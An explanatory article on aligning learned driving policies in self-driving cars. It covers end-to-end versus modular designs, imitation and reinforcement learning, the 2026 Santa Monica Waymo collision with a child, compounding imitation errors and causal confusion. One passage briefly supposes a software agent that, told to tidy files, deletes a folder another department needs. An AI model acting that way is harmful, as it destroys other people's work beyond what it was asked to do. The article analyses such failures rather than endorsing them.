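# Aligning learned driving policies in autonomous vehicles

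## How a car learns to drive, and what it means to align one

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into levels by who is responsible for the driving. In a Level 2 system, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road and is ready to take over. A Level 4 system does not need this person while it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

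Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs Level 4 taxis. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million miles with no human driver. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to private owners. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dossier in support of European approval, classes it as Level 2. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, supplies driving software to manufacturers such as Nissan and builds no cars itself.

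In all three companies' cars, neural networks make many or all of the driving decisions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training process adjusts to fit data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The car's policy is the function that turns what the car senses into what it does next. For example, it might take in images of a cyclist ahead and output a gentle deceleration. Aligning the policy means making the car behave as the people it serves and affects intend, including meeting expectations that nobody wrote down.

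### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose the car comes up behind that cyclist. Its cameras pick up colour and text, so they can detect lane markings and traffic lights. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain or fog. Waymo combines all three. Tesla relies on eight cameras to see the road, and Wayve trains one model for many sensor arrangements, some with cameras alone.

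The policy then produces a trajectory, the planned path over the next few seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a research model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that takes in images from several cameras and a short record of the car's own motion. It outputs 64 future points, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading, so the plan covers the next 6.4 seconds. For each point the model predicts an acceleration and a curvature. Acceleration changes the speed, speed and curvature change the heading, and speed and heading change the position. This keeps the path within what a car can physically follow.

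On NVIDIA's test vehicle the whole computation took 99 milliseconds, in which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 1.4 metres. A controller, usually a separate piece of software, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. By then new images have arrived, and the policy plans again. Wayve's network has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. A car that replans at that rate carries out only the start of a six-second plan before a newer one replaces it.

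Tesla's network outputs the next steering and acceleration directly rather than a trajectory, as Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, explained in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He put the input for a 30-second window at roughly two billion tokens, the units into which a network divides its data, and the output at two tokens. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), favours trajectories because other software can check a path for collisions, discomfort or leaving the road before the car moves, whereas a bare steering command offers much less to check.

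### Separate modules or one network

Engineers traditionally split driving into modules. A perception module reports a bicycle 20 metres ahead, a prediction module estimates where it will be in three seconds, a planning module picks a path and a control module executes it. Each module has a clear task, and engineers can read the messages between modules, so they can usually locate a fault. But a module can discard information that a later one needs. For example, a perception module can score well at detecting bicycles and still not pass on a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*.

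End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust weights throughout the network, including those that process raw pixels, so the network can retain whatever cues improve the driving. Elluswamy said that Tesla had worked on a modular system because it was much easier to debug, and gave it up because "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a puddle on a two-way road. Steering around it means entering the oncoming lane, so a programmer would have to measure the harm of a splash and the risk of a head-on collision on the same scale. A network trained on human driving learns the trade-off from examples.

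Wayve's main argument is that its system generalises. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview, chief executive Alex Kendall said that Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after it first drove in that city and first handled that vehicle. This suggests that the system adapts quickly, but a press demonstration doesn't measure how often it fails. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* argues that an end-to-end network may reach a few hours between failures fairly easily, but that driverless operation needs orders of magnitude more, and each tenfold gain is harder than the last. Mobileye sells a competing system, and its claim about later gains is a forecast that road data could disprove.

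The other objection is that joint models are hard to inspect. Guan and colleagues observe that when one fails, engineers may struggle to tell which part was responsible, and that joint training can let the network rely on a shortcut, such as the car's own speed, instead of the visual evidence. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and nobody can press refresh on a car. Kendall replies that good tools now exist for studying such networks, and that it is naive to expect any complex intelligent machine to be traceable to a single line of code. Elluswamy points out that engineers can prompt Tesla's network for extra outputs, including a three-dimensional map of occupied space and explanations in plain language. Those explanations may not reflect what actually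 produced the steering.

Many current systems fall between the two designs. They train everything jointly but keep some readable intermediate results. For Guan and colleagues, the useful question is which of these interfaces must stay fixed for safety and debugging. Waymo's system is the best-documented commercial hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and generates trajectories. Training signals run through the whole model, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate validation layer, which itself uses AI, checks every proposed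 trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

Kendall thinks that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he also says that Wayve cannot just add data and hope hallucinations disappear, and that its architecture has to support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The companies therefore differ less than their slogans suggest. Each of the three trains the parts of its system jointly, but they still disagree about how much readable structure to keep and whether something outside the driving network should be able to block its plan. The evidence so far is mostly each company's account of its own product, which cannot settle the disagreement.

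### How the network learns, and how engineers test it

Training usually starts with imitation learning. The network receives recordings of human driving, and training adjusts its weights until its trajectory resembles the driver's. From clips of drivers slowing behind a cyclist, waiting for a gap and passing, it learns to do the same. Tesla says its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". A known weakness of the method is that a car that drifts slightly from the human path enters situations that the recordings barely contain, and its errors compound. Rare events pose a similar problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that imitation gives a policy a good start but cannot by itself keep it safe in unfamiliar conditions.

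Reinforcement learning works by trial and a numerical reward. A simulated vehicle cuts across three lanes, the policy brakes in time and earns points, or it collides and loses them. At Waymo a separate model, the Critic, grades the driving for safety, legality, smooth progress and comfort, and its judgements feed the rewards. The difficulty is that training usually squeezes all of these aims into one number, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

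reward = *a* × safety + *b* × progress + *c* × comfort + *d* × legality

Whoever chooses the weights *a* to *d* decides, in effect, how many seconds of passenger delay are acceptable for each extra centimetre of space given to a cyclist.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model that outputs driving actions, often with a written explanation. When the car is behind the cyclist, for example, the VLA Alpamayo-R1 might generate an explanation that the car is slowing because a bicycle occupies the lane, and then generate the slowing trajectory. A world model predicts how the scene will develop, given the car's actions. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images while the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. Developers use world models to train and test policies.

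There are two main kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the network receives the recorded approach to the cyclist, and engineers compare its planned trajectory with what the human did next. The plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on the road, so if it pulls out too early, it has to continue from what it sees in the wrong lane. Waymo also uses "open-loop" for replays in which the car can move but the surrounding traffic ignores it, which Guan and colleagues list separately as non-reactive simulation. Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but the recorded path shows only what one driver did on one occasion, so a safe alternative can score badly. Elluswamy also warned of the opposite error, in which a policy's open-loop results "might look amazing" but not carry over to how the car drives.

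### How developers align text models

The best-known method of alignment comes from chatbots. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The network becomes fluent but has no particular tendency to help, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers next train it on example answers written by people. Then people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the first network towards answers that the second scores highly. *Alpamayo-R1* justifies going beyond imitation on the grounds that copying what an expert did is only a proxy for what the expert was trying to achieve. Driving research borrows this sequence, with imitation first and rewards or comparisons afterwards, though a moving car complicates every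 stage.

### Whose intentions count

At least four parties have a claim on how a car drives. The passenger wants to arrive on time and in comfort. Other road users, who never agreed to share the road with the car, want to stay safe and to be able to predict what it will do. Lawmakers set the traffic rules. The operator, whether a taxi company or a manufacturer, wants a service that works and no scandals. Kendall reports that carmakers also want a driving personality that matches their brand.

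In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists in automated driving about an everyday conflict. A passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its speed, but a cyclist ahead is travelling half as fast. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no legal passing place is in sight.

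Overtaking the cyclist saves the passenger time but breaks the lawmakers' rule against crossing a double line. Staying behind makes the passenger late and can also bother the cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a simulation study, assumes from earlier research that a cyclist feels crowded by a car less than 8 metres away and tolerates close following for about 5 seconds. The operator has to weigh a complaint about lateness against a video of its car crossing the line.

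The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. The framework that Suryana and colleagues built from their answers permits limited departures from the law when strict compliance would defeat more important values. Twelve of the 18 specialists were academics and six came from industry, and the researchers began recruiting in their own professional networks. The answers are a considered proposal for ranking the four parties' claims, but they are not evidence that cyclists or legislators would accept the ranking.

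A version of the conflict has already reached regulators. In its European dossier, Tesla requests an exemption that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 driving samples in which its system had gone over the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This supports the claim that the car fits in with other drivers, but it is little evidence that the car does what lawmakers intended, since a policy trained on drivers who habitually speed will learn to speed as well.

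### Unable, or trained towards the wrong thing

Suppose the car clips the cyclist's handlebar while overtaking. It may have been unable to pass safely because the cameras lost the cyclist in low sun, or because the training data included too few bicycles for the network to judge the gap. Better sensors, more varied data or a larger model would then help. But the network may have located the cyclist accurately and passed close because its training favoured doing so, either through a reward that overvalued progress or through recordings of drivers who pass cyclists too closely. In that case, more training of the same kind would make the car more skilled at passing too closely.

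A crash report alone is rarely enough to determine which it was, because the time, place, speeds and damage can be identical in both cases. Routine safety statistics such as collision rate have the same gap. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that they capture the outcome of a manoeuvre, not whether the decision responded to the right considerations. A car with no collisions may still drive in ways that people find unsuitable.

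Engineers need more than the report to tell these explanations apart. They can check whether the system detected the cyclist, which is easier when it keeps an explicit list of detected objects. They can also rerun the scene in simulation and change one thing at a time. If the car no longer passes close to the cyclist in good light, perception is probably at fault. If it still does so with the cyclist correctly located, the objective becomes a more likely cause, although the system may instead have predicted the cyclist's movement poorly.

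*CARE-Drive* applies a similar method to vision-language models. It tested them on a cyclist-overtaking scene with and without a written statement of the relevant human reasons, and varied details such as the time until an oncoming car would arrive and whether another vehicle was waiting behind. Stating the reasons moved the models' decisions towards the one experts recommended, though the models responded unevenly to the different details. If a model reaches the recommended decision when given the reasons, it was evidently able to produce that decision, so inability cannot fully explain its answer without them. However, these models chose a manoeuvre from a described scene and did not steer a car.

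## The Santa Monica collision: why driving is harder to align than text

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Two federal agencies opened investigations: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which looks for safety defects in vehicles and can order a recall. Waymo says the car detected the girl immediately and braked hard. It is still unclear whether the car was driving as people would want before she came into view.

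### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from a school surveillance camera and the car. At about 8:30 a.m. the car, a Jaguar I-Pace, dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left, empty, onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane, facing the junction the car had just left.

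The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue by its right rear door. She moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV that stood between her and the approaching taxi. The taxi braked and hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The taxi stopped almost immediately. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the taxi to the side of the road.

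Other accounts differ in some details. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened that agency's investigation five days after the crash, describes the child running from behind a "double parked" SUV. The NTSB's description of a queue is the better guide because it came later and rests on video. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that witnesses called 911, which doesn't rule out a call from Waymo as well. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company is the only source for the impact speed, which the NTSB's preliminary report does not give.

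It is also unclear whether the car had been speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it was probably over the limit moments earlier, because the limit beside the school is 15 mph. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph stretch, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone. Under hard braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3 metres, which leaves 9 metres between the end of the zone and the point where braking began. A car could go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration. The car may have obeyed both limits, or it may already have been doing 17 mph inside the slower zone. The preliminary report does not include the speed record needed to tell which happened.

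Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have announced a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, did not determine a probable cause. A Reuters article of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no outcome. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, describes that investigation as continuing. School Bus Fleet reported that a detailed NTSB report on another Waymo investigation would take one to two years. A similar timetable would put the Santa Monica report in 2027 or early 2028.

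### What counts as appropriate caution

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the presence of children. The opening document notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were in the area. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 cars running Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. It also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, "including but not limited to" whether they obey posted speed limits. A car could therefore obey every posted limit and still fail to exercise appropriate caution.

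A simple calculation shows why the speed before the girl appeared matters so much. For a car that brakes at a constant rate:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

With Waymo's figures of 17 and 6 mph, the last term comes to 289 − 36 = 253. With the same braking and distance, a car that started at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped just as it reached the girl. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo's figures are rounded and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. But it suggests that driving a mile or two per hour slower could have prevented the collision. A careful driver who noticed the school and the queue might have slowed down that much without a sign requiring it.

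NHTSA later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and how its cars detect and classify "children and groups of children". It requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to a collision, with extra views of the system's internal data wherever the video did not make the behaviour clear. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system failed to detect that it was passing a school at drop-off time, or detected this and gave it little weight.

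### Waymo's comparison with an attentive human

Waymo claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and presents its car's lower speed as a safety benefit. The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model of a human driver. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company relied on its older model, which appears to be NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict").

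NIEON represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Its central ingredient is response time, which Waymo's researchers fitted to data from human drivers. To time a response they need a starting point, and as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, real traffic often has no clear one. The researchers start the clock when surprising evidence first appears, for example when a child begins to emerge from behind a car. The ramp-up time is the interval from then until the surprising event has fully developed. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the relationship as a straight line:

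response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds quickly to a child who darts out, and more slowly to a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. Waymo can raise or lower the intercept to make this driver slower or faster, and it uses a faster driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation then runs braking alone and swerving to either side, and keeps the best result.

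In some respects this is a demanding standard. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver is always so attentive, and they cite a study of reconstructed fatal collisions in which NIEON, replacing the driver who had to respond, prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. However, the Santa Monica figure is sensitive to small changes in response time. If the human and the car brake equally hard, at about 8 metres per second squared, the human only has to start braking about a quarter of a second later to account for the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph. Waymo's post gives neither the response time nor the braking force it assumed. The Robot Report noted that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but that does not mean independent reviewers checked how the company applied it to this crash.

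The comparison also leaves out the approach to the queue. NIEON models when a driver reacts to a conflict that has already begun, so it cannot show whether an attentive person would have been driving more slowly beforehand. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), that can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts how the scene could develop and scores its current plan against preferences that include making progress, avoiding collisions and keeping a safety margin. As the plan becomes less suitable, a measure of surprise accumulates, and once it passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. The researchers compared the model with human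 data on a braking vehicle ahead, an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the lane and a vehicle that fails to give way. None of these conflicts involved a pedestrian, and Waymo's announcement gives no ReD result for Santa Monica. Waymo's published comparison therefore concerns the car's reaction, and NHTSA's question about caution remains open.

### Six differences from a model that only answers in text

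A driving policy's outputs change its next input. The taxi's position on 24th Street and its speed of 17 mph resulted from a long series of small decisions it had made since leaving Pearl Street. If it had pulled away more gently, its cameras would have recorded a different scene, so an open-loop test on the recording cannot show what would have happened if the taxi had approached more slowly. Errors can also accumulate, because each one affects the inputs to later decisions. A chatbot also receives a new input after each answer, but the user writes it and can correct a misunderstanding before acting on the answer.

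A car also has to respond faster than a chatbot. Hard braking slows a car from 17 to 6 mph in about 0.6 seconds, so a delay too short for a chatbot's user to notice can change the severity of an injury. A chatbot can also decline to answer, which sometimes fails a person who needed help but usually changes nothing. For a car, stopping is an action with consequences. It was the right action on 24th Street. But Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes clusters of Waymo taxis standing motionless at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. They blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo's collision tests have a related gap. Kusano and colleagues leave out later collisions that could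 follow when the car stops or changes lane to avoid the first one, because estimating them would require predicting how bystanders behave.

Nobody can undo an injury. Waymo's tests partly account for this by counting a simulated impact as a serious injury event once the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 1.5% for a child, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian. Text can also cause permanent harm, for instance when someone follows bad medical advice, but that person first reads the advice and decides to act on it. On 24th Street, no human decision came between the policy's output and the impact.

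The girl had not chosen to use Waymo. The taxi was empty, so the people at risk were all outside it, and none of them had agreed to Waymo's terms of service or could switch the car off. They rely on regulators, courts and local government to represent them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Santa Monica had already sued Waymo in December over the overnight operation of two charging stations. A chatbot's answers can also hurt people who don't use it, for example through a defamatory article, but usually only after the user publishes or acts on them.

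People can recognise much of the behaviour they want from a car but have not written it down. The posted limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and the car was doing 17. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl harder. This counts in Waymo's favour, but it doesn't establish what speed was suitable beside that queue. The Los Angeles Times recalls an earlier case in which a Waymo taxi ran over a cat as it pulled away, while a woman crouched beside the car trying to coax the animal out. Critics said that a human driver would easily have realised something was wrong. Chatbots also have to meet unwritten expectations, such as knowing when to be brief with someone who is upset, so this difference is weaker than the others.

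Finally, no person could have reviewed the taxi's decision before it took effect, whereas a chatbot's user can read a draft email and delete it. Other software can check a trajectory in time, as Waymo's validation layer does. In the NTSB's account, the remote agent becomes involved only after the collision. NHTSA's review of the decision, for which it requested video, planned paths and explanations, came months later.

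### The case that driving is easier

In other ways, developers of a driving policy have a simpler task than chatbot developers. A taxi has one job, to carry people to their destination without hurting anyone. A chatbot may have to help with a bereavement, a tax return and a programming error, and reasonable people will disagree about which answers were good. Traffic law already sets out a large part of what a car should do. Engineers can measure outcomes, since they can check whether a car touched a pedestrian and estimate the injury from its speed. Millions of people also demonstrate the task every day.

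These advantages allow testing that would be hard to reproduce for general conversation. Kusano and colleagues gather conflicts from crash databases, road testing and closed tracks, where mannequins replace pedestrians if a test would be too dangerous for people. They account for conditions such as low sun or an object that hides another road user. In simulation, new software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries for each type of conflict, so skill at avoiding cars cannot make up for poor performance around pedestrians. The tests are meant to take several weeks for each new version of the software. A company can therefore test software on many variations of the Santa Monica scene before releasing it to the public, and compare each result with an explicit standard.

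Those tests largely don't address NHTSA's question, however, because they measure the response to another road user's surprising action, whereas appropriate caution concerns the driving beforehand. Most trips past a school end without a collision whether the driver was careful or not, so it is hard to judge caution from the outcomes that are easiest to measure. Schumann and colleagues also note that driving datasets often contain too little collision avoidance for a network to learn humanlike responses from data alone. Driving is much harder to specify and measure beside a queue of cars outside a school than on an ordinary stretch of road.

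Another objection is that the six differences depend on comparing a car with a model that only writes. Many language models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a company's files deletes a folder that another department needs. Its next step takes place in a system without that folder. The people who lose their work never chose the agent, and the instruction to tidy up did not specify which old files mattered. If the agent was running unattended and there was no backup, nobody reviewed the deletion and it can't be reversed.

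### Which differences survive

A chatbot with tools shares three of driving's problems: feedback from its own actions, risk to outsiders and unwritten expectations. These arise whenever a system acts in the world. Such a chatbot can also cause permanent harm, but developers can often limit this by keeping backups, letting it work on a copy, or requiring a person's approval before it deletes anything or spends money.

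Most of these precautions depend on the agent being able to wait, and a car in traffic usually can't. It has to act within a fraction of a second, before a person can check the decision, and stopping may create a new danger. Some software agents, such as those that trade shares or block network intruders, face similar pressure, but a car normally faces it on every journey, and its mistakes can injure people.

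Driving is therefore harder to align than text mainly because people cannot supervise individual decisions as the car makes them, although good driving is often easier to define and measure than a good answer. Correction comes too late, so the policy needs to be cautious before a danger is visible. When the girl came out from behind the Suburban, the taxi could still brake, but its speed past the queue was already set.

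## Copying human drivers: policies that learn the wrong cause

Developers usually teach a policy everyday habits, such as how fast to pass a queue of cars outside a school, by training it to imitate human drivers. A network can copy those drivers very accurately and still drive badly. Small errors can compound once the car leaves the path a human would have taken. The network can also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies a driver's decision instead of its cause.

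### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, so that one minute of driving takes T = 600 decisions. In situations taken from human drives, it chooses wrongly once in 10,000 decisions on average, an error rate of e = 0.0001. If each error spoiled one decision and had no further effect, the expected number of bad decisions in a minute would be:

T × e = 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06

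However, this error rate only describes situations that human drivers reached. After a bad decision the car may be half a metre too close to the kerb, where the network has few examples to draw on. In the worst case, it gets every remaining decision wrong. The chance of an error somewhere in the minute is about 6%. If errors are equally likely at any moment, the first one spoils about 300 decisions on average, and the expected total is about 18. The total is highest if the whole 6% falls on the very first decision, because each error then spoils the entire minute:

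(T × e) × T = T² × e = 0.06 × 600 = 36

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitating policy's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps in this way. The figure of 36 is a worst-case bound, which some artificial problems reach. Errors often compound less on a real road, because a car that drifts a few centimetres still has a familiar view of the lane and can steer back.

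The best-known remedy is to train the policy on situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network first learns from the expert's own driving. It then drives, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it got into. Engineers add these examples to the earlier data, retrain the network on everything and repeat. If the final policy has an error rate of e in its own situations, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most:

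u × T × e

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 0.06. If the expert needs a second to correct the car, u might be 10 and the bound 0.6. If the error leaves the car beyond recovery, u can be as large as 600, and the bound returns to 36. DAgger therefore deals with drift but offers little protection against a single irreversible mistake. The comparison between 36 and 0.06 also assumes that the network can be as accurate in the messier situations its own driving creates as it was on human drives.

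DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. It is more dangerous to use on public roads, because someone has to let an unfinished policy drive to find out where it goes wrong, and a crash can't be undone by restarting as it can in a game.

Later theory suggests that drift can be even worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look benign. When a model chooses from a fixed set of tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. Some driving models output continuous actions and others output tokens. The exponential result concerns specially constructed problems, so it shows that such growth is possible, but not that it happens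 in a typical car. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes from this line of work that a better learning procedure alone cannot remove the problem. It proposes that the policy commit to several actions at a time, and that demonstrators explore around their usual path. In traffic, a longer commitment makes the car slower to respond to a child who runs into the road.

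### The brake light on the dashboard

The second failure can occur even when the network predicts human driving almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two networks learn from the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both networks score well on the recordings, but only the one with the dashboard covered drives well.

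Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds because of a pedestrian, and the camera takes ten frames a second. The brake indicator light is off in the first frame of braking and on in the other 19. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will match the driver in 19 of the 20 frames without detecting the pedestrian. When the network drives the car, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake.

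This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but did not cause it. Ordinary validation, which checks predictions on recordings held back from training, does not reveal it, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too.

The dashboard was a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, they printed a small number on the screen showing the player's previous action. A network with the number in its input predicted held-out expert moves better than a network without it, but played the game worse.

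For driving, they pointed to earlier results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, the policy with the history covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. These results suggest causal confusion but do not prove it, because the collision figures varied widely and the original experiment was not designed to test for it.

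Recordings alone often cannot show which cue the driver used, but an intervention can. If someone switched the dashboard light on at random, the driver would drive as before. De Haan and colleagues used this idea to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. It worked less well when each input mixed several features of the scene, as is usual with camera images, and the researchers had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

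### When a policy copies its own past

In a real car, the misleading cue is often the car's own recent motion. Vehicles mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can predict a driver's next second quite accurately by extending the previous one. Researchers call this the copycat problem. For example, in nearly every recorded frame of a car waiting at a red light, the car is still waiting a tenth of a second later. A policy that has learned that stationary cars stay stationary will be right almost all the time, but it may fail to move when the light turns green. It might also fail to slow down when passing a school.

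Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, designed a closed-loop test for this. A copycat can score well on ordinary tests because the recorded future depends so heavily on the recorded past. The researchers kept the past the same and changed the destination, so a car that had been about to go straight might now have to turn left. They took 3,888 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, each with one second of recorded motion. They then searched the connected lanes from the car's position at the end of that second for other destinations it could reach by turning, changing lane or continuing straight. Each new destination was as far from the start as the recorded one. The expanded set had about 9,096 scenarios.

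The imitation baseline was MTR, a network that had performed very well at predicting movements in the same Waymo data. It proposes six possible trajectories and normally follows the most probable one. In that form, it reached the goal in 51.0% of the recorded scenarios (roughly 1,980 successes) but only 20.6% of the expanded set (roughly 1,870), so the additional goals brought no extra successes. This is unsurprising, since it was not given the goal. For a fairer comparison, Zhou and colleagues made it follow whichever trajectory ended nearest the goal, which raised its success rate to 30.8%.

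They then added reinforcement learning. A second network received MTR's internal features together with the car's position, speed and goal. It learned by trial and error in the simulator, with rewards for progress, smoothness and arrival, and penalties for leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle. In Zhou and colleagues' results, a run counted as "stuck" if the car did not arrive, crash or leave the road.

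| Scenarios and training | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded goals, imitation | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Recorded goals, imitation and reinforcement | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Expanded goals, imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Expanded goals, reinforcement only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Expanded goals, imitation and reinforcement | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

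The combined policy reached many more of the new goals, and imitation clearly gave it a useful start, since reinforcement learning alone almost never succeeded. Zhou and colleagues say the combination improves both safety and adaptability, but their figures don't support the claim about safety. On the expanded set, the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%. Cars that used to get stuck now moved, but about half of them collided or left the road. Among the runs that didn't get stuck, the share that reached the goal fell slightly, from 56% to 50%.

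Changing the reward did little to help. When the researchers multiplied the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by five, the off-road rate fell from 26.8% to 23.9%, but collisions rose from 23.0% to 27.3%. This shows that increasing safety penalties does not guarantee safer driving, although the training was small, with about 10,000 scenarios, and better reinforcement learning might do much better.

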